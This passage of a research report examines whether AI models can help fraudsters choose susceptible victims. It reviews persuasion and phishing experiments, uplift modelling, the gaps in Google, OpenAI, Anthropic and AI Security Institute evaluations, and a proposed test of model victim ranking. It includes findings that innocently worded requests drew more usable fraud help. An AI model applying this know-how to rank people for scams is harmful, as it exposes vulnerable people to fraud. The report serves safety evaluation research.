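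No real people took part in the experiment. One model wrote the users and another decided how they would react, so the researchers' instructions determined how recognisable and consistent the gullible users were. Real people who are easy to influence do not share a favourite colour, and if the differences between them and everyone else are faint or keep changing, a model might not learn to identify them from the same training. The experiment shows that a model will pick out a small group when a reliable cue exists and it is rewarded for using it, but not whether real victims give off such a cue.

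A fraudster would learn from payments, which are much scarcer than ratings. Most fraudsters who tried this method would have too few known victims to learn from, which is the problem Herley described. An operation as large as the dating-app studio, where at least 25,000 users bought messages, would have enough.

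## Persuasion experiments: choosing the person compared with tailoring the message

A persuader can use information about people to tailor the message or to choose whom to address. Experiments with AI models have mostly tested tailoring, but their results are often cited as evidence about "targeting" in general.

"Microtargeting", a common term in research on political advertising, covers both choosing who receives a message and tailoring the message to them. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency bought a Facebook advert that told Black voters not to vote, and used the platform's interest categories to show it to African Americans. Everyone who saw the advert saw the same wording, so it was targeted through the choice of recipients.

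Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, recorded the adverts that a representative sample of Americans saw in the six weeks before that election. Adverts that discouraged voting went disproportionately to non-white people living in majority-minority counties in battleground states. People who saw such adverts were 1.86% less likely to vote than similar people who did not, though this was not a randomised experiment. The advertisers probably picked these people because of how they would otherwise have voted, which is more like picking fraud victims for their wealth than for their credulity.

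### When choosing people pays

Treatment-effect heterogeneity is how much a message's effect varies from person to person. The effect on one person is the difference between what she does after receiving the message and what she would have done without it. If that difference is about the same for everybody, it does not matter who gets the message.

Suppose a charity can afford to write to 200 people out of 1,000, and its letter raises the average person's chance of giving by four percentage points. In one town, the letter adds four points to everybody's chance. In another, it adds 16 points for 200 people and one point for the other 800, which also averages four. The table shows how many extra gifts the 200 letters would bring in:

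| How the charity uses its letters | Everyone moves 4 points | 200 people move 16 points, 800 move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard letter to random people | 8 | 8 |
| Tailored letter that works 25% better, to random people | 10 | 10 |
| Standard letter to the most responsive people | 8 | 32 |

Tailoring the message helps equally in both towns. Choosing people doesn't increase gifts in the first town but quadruples them in the second. Even a poor ranking that found only half of the 200 responsive people would bring in 17 gifts.

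An experiment that measured only the average effect would show the same four-point effect in both towns. Researchers also cannot see how one person would have behaved both with and without the letter, so they have to compare groups to find out whether the effect varies between people.

### What tailoring adds

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from a 2017 Facebook field experiment by Sandra Matz and colleagues, involving more than 3.5 million people. As *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* explains, the researchers predicted users' personalities and showed them adverts written to match, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience. Matched adverts led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. Purchases are better evidence than opinions, but Facebook's software decides which eligible users see an advert, and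 it favours those who are predicted to respond. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring may therefore have come from selection that the researchers did not plan.

Matz and colleagues later tested adverts written by ChatGPT, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In one study, participants read adverts for an iPhone aimed at different personalities and said how much they would hypothetically pay for the phone. For the advert aimed at extraverts, people one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more. The result also supports selection as much as tailoring, since a seller with only that advert would do better to show it to extraverts.

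In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters personal information about their opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who didn't have it. This widely quoted figure combines the effects of changing the debater and adding the information. When GPT-4 had the information, the odds were 48.7% higher than when it didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

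The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the difference was not significant (P = 0.07). The larger figure is still cited as if it measured tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives 81.2% as the gain from personalisation and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its own experiment used only tailored persuasive texts, so it cannot show whether tailoring helped.

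Larger political experiments have found little or no gain from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed 8,587 Americans either one message of about 200 words written by GPT-4 or no message. Generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 points on average. Messages tailored to facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, moved it by 4.83 points, and messages tailored to the wrong facts by 3.12. The gap between generic and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant, and giving GPT-4 more facts did not reliably help. One explanation they suggest is that the model wrote for a stereotype of each group, which may have put off real members. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that this one result does not show that AI cannot tailor messages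 effectively.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a small gain with a much bigger sample. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Giving the models personal information about participants, or training them with it, added 0.43 points to their effect on opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) reports that AI messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, with no evidence that customised messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

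Matching political adverts to personality has done somewhat better. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found a small but consistent advantage. In their simulation, matched adverts persuaded about 2,490 more people for every 100,000 who saw them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that the advantage remained.

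These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different traits and messages and measured different outcomes. Tailoring probably does usually help a little, and better writing helps more. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by AI and by human copywriters. When both wrote for a particular personality, participants preferred the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, which was no better than chance. When both wrote for everyone, participants preferred the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. The models in all these experiments are now old, and newer ones may be better at tailoring.

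### Tailored phishing emails

Phishing is closer to fraud than political argument is, and one phishing experiment is often cited as proof of what AI can do with personal data. In that experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent each of 101 volunteers recruited around universities one of four kinds of email. The paper is the journal version of the study that put the cost of an AI-written email at a few cents. Participants had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and every link led to a survey.

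| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

The jump from 12% to 54% does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because the spam also differed from the other emails in its wording, offer and supposed sender. The experts' emails are a more useful comparison because they were only partly personalised, describing a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields. The AI wrote to each person about their own work, but its emails drew no more clicks than the experts' did.

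With only about 25 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference by chance. A formatting mistake also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those, 72% clicked, while about 38% of the other 13 did. If the mistake caused the extra clicks, the AI's emails may have done better than correctly formatted expert ones. Around 40% of the survey responses from the AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% from the expert group.

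Before writing, the AI compiled a profile of each recipient from public sources. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person. The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find than people on a stolen list would be.

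The software profiled people from a list of volunteers the researchers had already chosen, and each volunteer got a randomly assigned type of email. Nobody used the profiles to rule anyone out. The 88% therefore measures how often the AI got facts such as someone's projects and collaborators right, not whether it could tell who would click. Heiding and colleagues list gullibility in their profit model, but assume that an attacker cannot observe it before choosing targets. They hope to study which kinds of people click in a larger experiment.

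Selecting recipients can add less when the email is already very effective. If 54% of recipients click, even a perfect ranking has a lift of only 1.9, because the click rate among those selected can't exceed 100%. If 12% click, the lift could be more than eight. But a click is only an early step towards losing money. If only 1% of recipients eventually lose money, the maximum lift is 100, so a ranking could still help a lot even with a very effective email.

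### Experiments on whom to address

Marketers use uplift modelling to choose people by how much a message would change their behaviour. (Here "uplift" means a message's effect on a customer, not the gain a criminal gets from using an AI model.) A company sends an offer to one random group and withholds it from another, then compares the behaviour of similar customers in the two groups to estimate the offer's effect on each kind of customer. Political campaigns build persuadability scores for voters in much the same way.

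Uplift models exist because the people most likely to buy are often the wrong people to contact. Suppose a regular customer has a 90% chance of buying without a voucher and 91% with one, while an occasional customer has a 5% chance without it and 15% with it. A response model predicts only who will buy, so it selects the regular customer, whereas an uplift model selects the occasional customer because the voucher raises their chance by ten points instead of one.

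For most frauds, this distinction disappears. A person's chance of paying a fee to collect an invented prize is zero without the letter, so the letter's effect on him equals his chance of paying after he gets it. Epsilon's response models therefore estimated the same thing as uplift models, without needing a control group. This makes selection easier for a fraudster than for an honest marketer, who has to spend money on experiments to learn the same thing.

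A direct test of selection would send the same message to people picked by a ranking and people picked at random, then compare the results. Several experiments come close, including one described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. Ben Tappin and colleagues showed more than 23,000 people various video adverts about two policies, with a control group that saw none. They trained a model on the results and used it to pick adverts for over 5,000 new participants. Picking the advert by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Using more characteristics added no further benefit, and the benefit of targeting varied considerably between the two policies.

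Tappin's team had the data an uplift model needs, but used them to choose an advert for each person rather than to decide who should see one. Harukawa's *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect* also matched adverts to people, during the 2020 US presidential campaign, and reported an effect among voters who had no party allegiance and had not yet voted. If the gains were confined to those people, a campaign could have saved money by advertising only to them.

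A field experiment with a vaccination advert is closer to a test of selection, because the message stayed the same and the researchers measured what people did. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* estimates that the campaign produced about 104,000 extra vaccinations in 1,014 American counties that leaned towards Donald Trump, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. The advert worked better in counties that leaned towards him less strongly, though the evidence for this difference was only moderately strong. If the difference is real, a campaign with half the budget could have got more than half the vaccinations by choosing those counties.

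Commercial results look much bigger. Kim and colleagues cite randomised marketing trials in which microtargeting produced 150% to 183% more profit than conventional advertising. But a company that microtargets may choose better customers, show them better adverts or both, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

### Whether the political results apply to fraud

The main evidence that people respond alike to persuasion comes from Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). They tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans. On average, an advert moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people in battleground states and elsewhere. If people also responded alike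 to fraud, ranking them by how easy they are to deceive would be almost useless.

Coppock and colleagues ran four statistical tests for variation in people's responses. One showed more variation by party and type of state than chance would explain. For another test, they originally reported a P-value of 0.96, which *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects to 0.096. The differences were still small. But these comparisons could not detect a few very persuadable people, the kind a fraudster would look for, if they were spread evenly across parties and states.

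Other traits may matter more than party. Hackenburg and Margetts checked six characteristics and found that only age made a difference. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than they persuaded younger people, but one positive result in six checks could be luck. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on how much people knew about the topic, how involved they were in it and what they already believed.

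Even if a message moves everyone's opinion by the same amount, the people who act on it can be a small and distinctive group. Suppose belief in a prize letter runs from 0 to 100, and people pay the fee once their belief passes 80. If belief follows a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, about 0.4% of people pay. A better letter that raises everyone's belief by five points increases that to about 1%. All the new payers started between 75 and 80, so a fraudster who could find people in that range could get nearly all of them to pay by sending them the better letter.

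By the same calculation, tailoring looks more valuable for fraud than for politics. Raising everyone's belief by only 0.43 points, the average gain in the British experiments, would increase the number of payers by about 9%. But opinions do not always lead to payments. *Sensed but Not Told* also describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's style affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated.

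How much of the compliance comes from a small group of people probably depends on the scam. The repeated payments to Epsilon's clients suggest that people differ a lot in how they respond to postal frauds, but the people who complied with the fake government agency resembled those who did not. Choosing targets should help a fraudster more when his approach is crude and almost everyone rejects it than when it is convincing and deceives half the people who listen. A fraudster who uses AI to write a more convincing approach may therefore have less need to rank potential victims, at least until he asks for money.

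Fraudsters also learn from their results more easily than political campaigns do. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling goods on Facebook can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. A fraudster likewise knows who paid, although most fraudsters have few victims to learn from.

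## Model evaluations: what current tests measure and what they leave out

Persuasion experiments usually fix the audience and vary the message, and most safety tests of AI models do the same. These tests could miss a model that is good at choosing people but bad at persuading them. Suppose a model writes clumsy, implausible messages but can sort a list of strangers so that the people at the top are five times as likely as average to fall for a scam. The model would be very useful to a fraudster who contacts the victims himself.

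Whether a test would flag this model depends on who chooses the target and what the evaluators score. If the evaluators choose the target, the model can't use its skill at finding people who are easy to deceive. If they score only its messages, it will look safer than an ordinary chatbot.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which model abilities would call for extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Google calls this threshold exploratory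 and says it may change substantially.

The threshold's wording about interactions would exclude most victim selection. If a model picks 50 people from a file and a human caller then defrauds them, only the caller has interacted with the model, and the model did not manipulate him. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise describes the threshold as covering changes of belief and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions".

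Google words its cyberattack threshold more broadly than its manipulation threshold. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to increase expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Any kind of help could count, including advice on which organisation to attack. If Google had worded the manipulation threshold the same way, a ranked list of victims could also count, provided it led to enough harm.

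Most fraud would fall short of "severe scale". Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, and consumer fraud would fit there more naturally. Google has set thresholds in that tier for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. It says it may add others.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests a model's ability to manipulate people. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each study dealt with public policy, finance or health.

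Participants first rated their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then rated the belief again and could act on it, first by making a commitment in principle and then by committing money. In one version the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make up facts.

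The researchers measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour shifted compared with the control group, and how often the model used manipulative techniques. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the size of the effect varied by subject and country. But using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. Counting those techniques is therefore an unreliable way to judge harm, even when the model conducts the whole conversation.

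Akbulut and colleagues argue that a benchmark without human participants cannot measure manipulation, because success depends on how the other person responds. The same reasoning suggests that it matters who the other person is. But the researchers recruited all participants through crowd-work websites, and the model could not choose whom it talked to. A model that writes clumsily but is excellent at spotting gullible people would have barely changed anyone's beliefs in this test, and would have been judged low risk.

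The data might still be useful for studying selection. Participants answered questions about their trust in AI and how much they knew about it, so researchers could examine which kinds of people the model influenced most. This would help show how much people differ in susceptibility, but not whether a model can identify the more susceptible people in advance.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cybersecurity and AI research as a domain where future models may pose severe risks. Google therefore treats manipulation more formally in its safety testing than OpenAI does, but its experiments leave out victim selection.

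### OpenAI's changes since 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023 until April 2025. OpenAI then announced that it would handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The same update listed research areas that might later become tracked risks, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, but OpenAI did not name persuasion among them.

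Outside experts disagreed about the decision. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before a model is released.

Measuring persuasion requires people to persuade, but testing victim selection has less need of participants, because evaluators could check a model's ranking of potential victims against records of who has already complied with a scam. OpenAI's old persuasion category concerned how convincing a model's content was, however, so dropping it probably did not remove any test of victim selection.

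A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws on advanced AI in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". That phrase is broad enough to cover fraud, but the examples that follow are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

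OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for cyberattacks, with examples of each, but none for manipulation. It also doesn't specify a test for manipulation, so no test in it would flag a model that is good at ranking people by how easy they are to deceive. OpenAI says that its approach is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

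Monitoring might catch a fraudster who explains what he is doing, but it would be less likely to catch one whose request looks like routine marketing, as in the Epsilon case.

The framework comes closest to covering individual fraud in its section on loss of control, which deals with models that act on their own in ways that would be theft or extortion if a person did the same. A model that chose its own victims and took their money without instructions might fall under this section, but one that sorted a list of potential victims for a human fraudster would not.

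OpenAI is revising the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the revision in August, covers monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion or fraud.

### Anthropic's framework and its rules for users

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework for "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the policy in August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A model could be excellent at picking fraud victims without coming closer to either threshold.

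Anthropic addresses deception of the public mainly through its rules for users. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive campaigns, in force since 12 November, that combines rules previously spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers political and commercial deception, including hiding who is behind a message, using fake accounts to spread content and building the tools for an influence operation.

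Asking Claude to sort a spreadsheet of people by gullibility does not obviously break Anthropic's usage rules, although Anthropic could treat the request as part of a fraud or an invasion of privacy. Enforcing these rules also doesn't measure how well Claude can pick victims, because Anthropic can ban an account for profiling potential victims without knowing whether Claude's choices were any better than random.

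### The AI Security Institute's fraud tests

The AI Security Institute has run the most thorough published test of AI help with fraud. Mai and colleagues carried out 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, covering romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. For each scam, they considered a criminal without technical skills, a criminal with them and an organised group. They wrote 12 prompts for each combination of scam and perpetrator, two for each of six stages of fraud, and prepared one set with openly criminal wording and another with innocent-sounding wording. Police and policy experts checked that the prompts were realistic.

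GPT-4.1 graded each response from one to six on two scales. The first, actionability, measures whether a criminal could use the response straight away. A refusal gets a one, generic information gets a two, and ready-to-use material gets a four. The second scale measures how much the response adds to what a web search would find. On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored one or two, and 5.6% scored four or more.

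The second stage is intelligence gathering, or reconnaissance, and its target can be one person or a group. Mai and colleagues have not published the prompts, which could help criminals, and they describe no task in which a model has to choose from a list of people. The prompts were fixed in advance, so a model's answer about whom to target could not change later questions.

They did not publish results for separate stages either, so readers can learn little about reconnaissance from the overall figures. Reconnaissance accounts for 3,348 evaluations, a sixth of the total. Across all stages, 5.6% of evaluations gave a high actionability score. The share of reconnaissance responses that were ready to use could therefore be anywhere from zero to about a third, depending on how many of those high scores came from that stage.

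Even a prompt that asked for a ranking would be hard to grade on these scales. Suppose one model ranks 500 people accurately and another lists them in random order, and both write a confident sentence about each person. Both lists would look ready to use, so both might get a four for actionability. The grader would have no record of who actually fell for a scam to check the lists against.

The results reflect models' willingness to help more than the quality of their help. The AI Security Institute concludes in its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, that safety training, not capability, determined how much help a model gave. Larger and newer models did not generally give more. The highest predicted actionability score went to a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B that had been retrained to remove its safeguards. It probably scored well because it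 complied, and a small model that agrees to rank people may still do it badly.

The newest models in the test, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best available. Mai and colleagues gave very few scores of five or six. Those scores required a model to build tools that could carry out tasks, which they considered beyond the models of the time. Current models can do much more of that work, so 88.5% is not a reliable estimate for them.

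### Tests that count victims

Some researchers test whether people fall for a scam, which measures harm more directly than grading the model's output for usefulness. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2026), Heiding and Lermen tested whether six language models would write phishing emails, then sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers. The emails deceived 11% of them, or about 12 people.

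The researchers chose the recipients, who were volunteers and mainly had their age in common. The researchers did not send the same emails to younger people, so the result does not show that older people make better targets. No model had to predict which 12 of the 108 volunteers would respond. A model that predicted this perfectly would have a lift of nine, meaning that the people it picked would respond at nine times the rate of the whole group, but it might still be unable to write an email that deceives anyone.

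Mai and colleagues mention another experiment, in which a researcher used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate phishing messages for more than 600 British Members of Parliament. The targets again came from an existing list, in this case of elected officials.

The marketplace test in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, which Squire published in November 2026, uses simulated buyers who range from credulous to guarded. This range makes the test more relevant to victim selection than most, because some buyers are easier to deceive than others. Of 1,200 conversations, 61% ended in a payment.

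The test assigns buyers to the AI seller, so a seller that spotted a guarded buyer could adjust its story but could not switch to a more trusting buyer. Since 61% of buyers pay, even a seller that ranked them perfectly could find paying buyers only 1.6 times as often as by choosing at random. Squire's instructions also determine how credulous each buyer is, so a seller that learned to recognise the credulous ones might only be recognising how a language model plays a trusting person.

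Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders from scam compounds and also ran an experiment on building trust. It compared AI agents with human operators in text conversations that lasted for days, without telling participants which was which. When participants eventually received a request, 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. Commercial safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations.

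In a real scam compound, the team would have dropped some of these people after a few days. In the experiment, an operator, human or AI, could gain nothing by recognising them early.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* gives the models more freedom, because the first stage of its simulated frauds includes finding targets. An agent could therefore gain more victims by approaching the right users, except where it relied on public lures. But if one group of agents took more money than another, it would be hard to tell whether the group had chosen its victims better, written better messages or contacted more people.

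### Refusal benchmarks

Developers also use refusal benchmarks, which are sets of harmful requests that a safe model should turn down. *AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), contains 110 malicious tasks for AI agents in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. *AIR-Bench 2024*, by Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), has thousands of prompts in 314 categories taken from government regulations and company policies. Neither appears to have a category for susceptibility profiling, although such a request could come under fraud or, in AIR-Bench, unauthorised use of personal data.

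Adding a few victim-selection requests to existing tests would be easy, but it wouldn't show how well a model can identify people who are easy to deceive. AIR-Bench measures whether a model refuses. A model that agreed to pick the 20 most gullible people from a list would fail even if it picked them at random, and a model that refused would pass even if it could have picked them perfectly. AgentHarm also scores how much of a task an agent completes, but an agent can complete a ranking without ranking people accurately.

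Refusal benchmarks are also poorly suited to requests with legitimate uses. A bank might rank its customers by their risk of being scammed so it can warn them. If a benchmark counted every such ranking as harmful, it would give models a higher score for refusing the bank's request.

### The tests compared

The table compares each framework and test on the same questions. The last column is about the hypothetical model that ranks people well but writes badly.

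| Framework or test | Who chooses the target? | What do evaluators score? | Could the model raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation experiments (Akbulut and colleagues) | The researchers | Changes in belief and behaviour, and use of manipulative techniques | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Nobody, as it specifies no manipulation test before release | Nothing before release; OpenAI prefers to monitor use | Only after release |
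| Updated thresholds in Anthropic's Risk Report | Nobody, as they do not concern fraud | Automation of AI research, and help with new weapons | No |
| AI Security Institute fraud tests (Mai and colleagues) | Mostly the scenario | How usable each response is, and what it adds to a web search | Possibly, but a random ranking might score as well |
| Phishing emails to older volunteers | The researchers | Share of people deceived | No |
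| Marketplace scam | The test's design | Payments by simulated buyers | No |
| Romance-baiting experiment | The researchers | Trust, and compliance with a request | No |
| Multi-agent fraud benchmark | Partly the AI agents | Success in defrauding simulated users | Perhaps, if good choices made up for bad messages |
| AgentHarm and AIR-Bench | Mostly whoever wrote the request | Refusal and, in AgentHarm, completion of the task | Only for agreeing to help |

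### How far existing tests cover selection

Evaluators know that criminals choose and study their victims. Mai and colleagues begin their paper with reports of criminals using AI to profile victims, and two of their six stages cover choosing and studying victims. An evaluator could test selection by adding a task to either stage without changing the rest of the method.

A test can include a reconnaissance stage without measuring victim selection. Finding out that a particular widow is lonely is a different task from deciding which of 500 people to call. Mai and colleagues match their reconnaissance stage to three hostile uses of AI from a computer security list. Two of these, vulnerability research and infrastructure profiling, mainly involve finding weaknesses in computer systems, so a model could do well at both without being able to identify who is likely to believe a prize letter.

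A better reason for the company frameworks to leave selection out is that fraud rarely causes harm on the scale they address. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. People over 60 who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost about $38,500 each, so roughly 26,000 such losses would add up to $1 billion. The Epsilon client that bought nearly 100 lists took about 2% of that amount.

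Frauds by unrelated people using the same model would presumably not count as a single incident, even if victims lost several billion dollars in total. A company can reasonably reserve its strictest safeguards for weapons and large cyberattacks, but reported fraud losses already run to billions of dollars a year, which is a reason to test victim selection under a different heading. Google could include it in its lower tier, and a government body such as the AI Security Institute could justify a test without a catastrophic threshold.

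Companies might also argue that refusal training solves the problem, because a model that will not write a scam letter will probably not choose the recipients either. This is plausible when the user admits what he is doing, since openly criminal requests in the institute's tests mostly got refusals or basic information.

The argument is weaker when users hide their purpose. Innocent-sounding wording raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 points for information, although most responses were still of little use. Mai and colleagues also found that models' safeguards were stronger against openly criminal technical requests, such as those about exploiting security flaws, than against requests about manipulating people. They suggest that the boundary between legitimate and harmful help is less clear in social matters. It is especially unclear for a ranking of people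 by how easy they are to deceive, which a charity or a bank might also want.

Refusals make no difference to someone who runs a model without safeguards on his own computer, so all that matters for him is how accurately the model ranks people. In the institute's tests, 22.5% of responses from retrained models scored four or more for actionability, four times the overall rate.

Models have so far shown weak results at inferring personality from text, which suggests they may also be bad at ranking people by how easy they are to deceive, perhaps no better than a cheap list from a data broker. This is the most persuasive reason not to worry that current tests leave out victim selection, but it depends on experiments that used older models and measured something else. A direct test could confirm that models rank potential victims badly.

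### What a test of content can get wrong

Evaluators who don't test victim selection can misjudge which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose a fraudster has 1,000 names and time for 50 calls. Model A writes a script that deceives 10% of people, but it cannot rank them by how easy they are to deceive. Model B's script deceives only 4% of people, but the 50 it ranks highest are five times as likely as average to fall for it. On average, the fraudster would deceive 5 people using model A and 10 using model B, yet evaluators who measured only persuasion would rate model A as more than twice as dangerous.

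| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 people the script would deceive | 10% | 4% |
| Victims from 50 calls | 5 | 10 |
| Victims from contacting all 1,000 people | 100 | 40 |

With 50 calls, the fraudster would find twice as many victims with model B. If he could contact everyone cheaply, he would do better with model A, and the persuasion test would have ranked the models correctly. If he used both, and model B's ranking worked equally well for model A's script, 50 calls would find 25 victims. Testing each model's writing would not reveal this, because neither model has both abilities.

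The same problem affects comparisons of one company's models over time. If a new version is no more persuasive than the last but much better at judging from scattered information who is easy to deceive, its manipulation score will stay the same. The company may then conclude that the risk has not changed, even though it has increased from fraudsters who can call only a limited number of people.

European law already treats exploiting vulnerable people as a separate problem from using manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company could use Google's experiments to look for manipulative techniques, but it would learn much less about whether its model can find the people most vulnerable to them.

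Evaluators test targeting when they consider the harm serious enough. In 2026 Anthropic tested how well its models could locate people for military targeting, which, like victim selection, involves finding people rather than writing to them. This suggests that targeting is a specific enough ability to evaluate.

However, evaluators can score a model's ability to locate people more easily than its ability to rank them by susceptibility, because they can know where each person is. To score a ranking, they would need to know who had complied with a similar approach and what information about each person was available beforehand. Such records are rare, but the fake-agency experiment produced some because its participants had already answered questions and taken tests for years.

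## How a test of victim selection could be built

Researchers could test victim selection by giving a model the records of adults who took part in a harmless simulated scam, asking it to rank them by how likely they were to comply, and comparing the ranking with what they did. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a language model, but most of its parts have precedents. Researchers have run simulated scams for years and have recently begun checking models' predictions about individual people.

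### Finding a panel

The test needs a panel, a group of people whose records and responses to a scam the researchers already hold. For telephone fraud, the fake-agency experiment comes closest to providing one. For email, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) sent 182 adults two simulated phishing emails a day for 30 days and recorded who opened the emails, clicked a link or entered information (*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*).

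Much larger panels exist in workplaces. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports on 14,733 people who each received eight simulated phishing emails. Participants took a dangerous action on 4.1% of the emails, and about 25% of participants did so at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to do so each time, that share would have been about 29%, so the dangerous actions were somewhat concentrated in the same people. This gives a rough idea of how much people differ, which limits what any ranking can achieve. A simple statistical model fitted to these figures suggests that even a perfect ranking would have a lift of only a little over three in the top tenth for any one email.

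The nearest precedent for the prediction step is research on "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the models' predictions with the same person's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation was about 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reached 0.59 with existing German survey data. The two studies used different questions, and neither tested whether models could predict who would fall for a scam.

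Peng and colleagues also explain why a ranking can be useful even when the individual predictions are wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, and a model guesses 3 and 5. Both guesses are one point too high, but they put the two people in the right order. A fraudster needs only the order, so the test should score how well the model ranks people.

The records should resemble what a fraudster might plausibly have, which rules out memory tests and scam-awareness scores. Researchers should remove names and switch off web search so that the model cannot look anyone up. They should also run the test with demographic facts alone, to see how much the rest of the record adds. In the digital-twin studies, models achieved a correlation of 0.145 from demographics alone, about three-quarters of what they achieved with the full records.

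### Baselines and a worked example

The test needs to compare the model's ranking with four alternatives: random choice, age alone, a simple response model of the kind brokers sell, and a human analyst's ranking.

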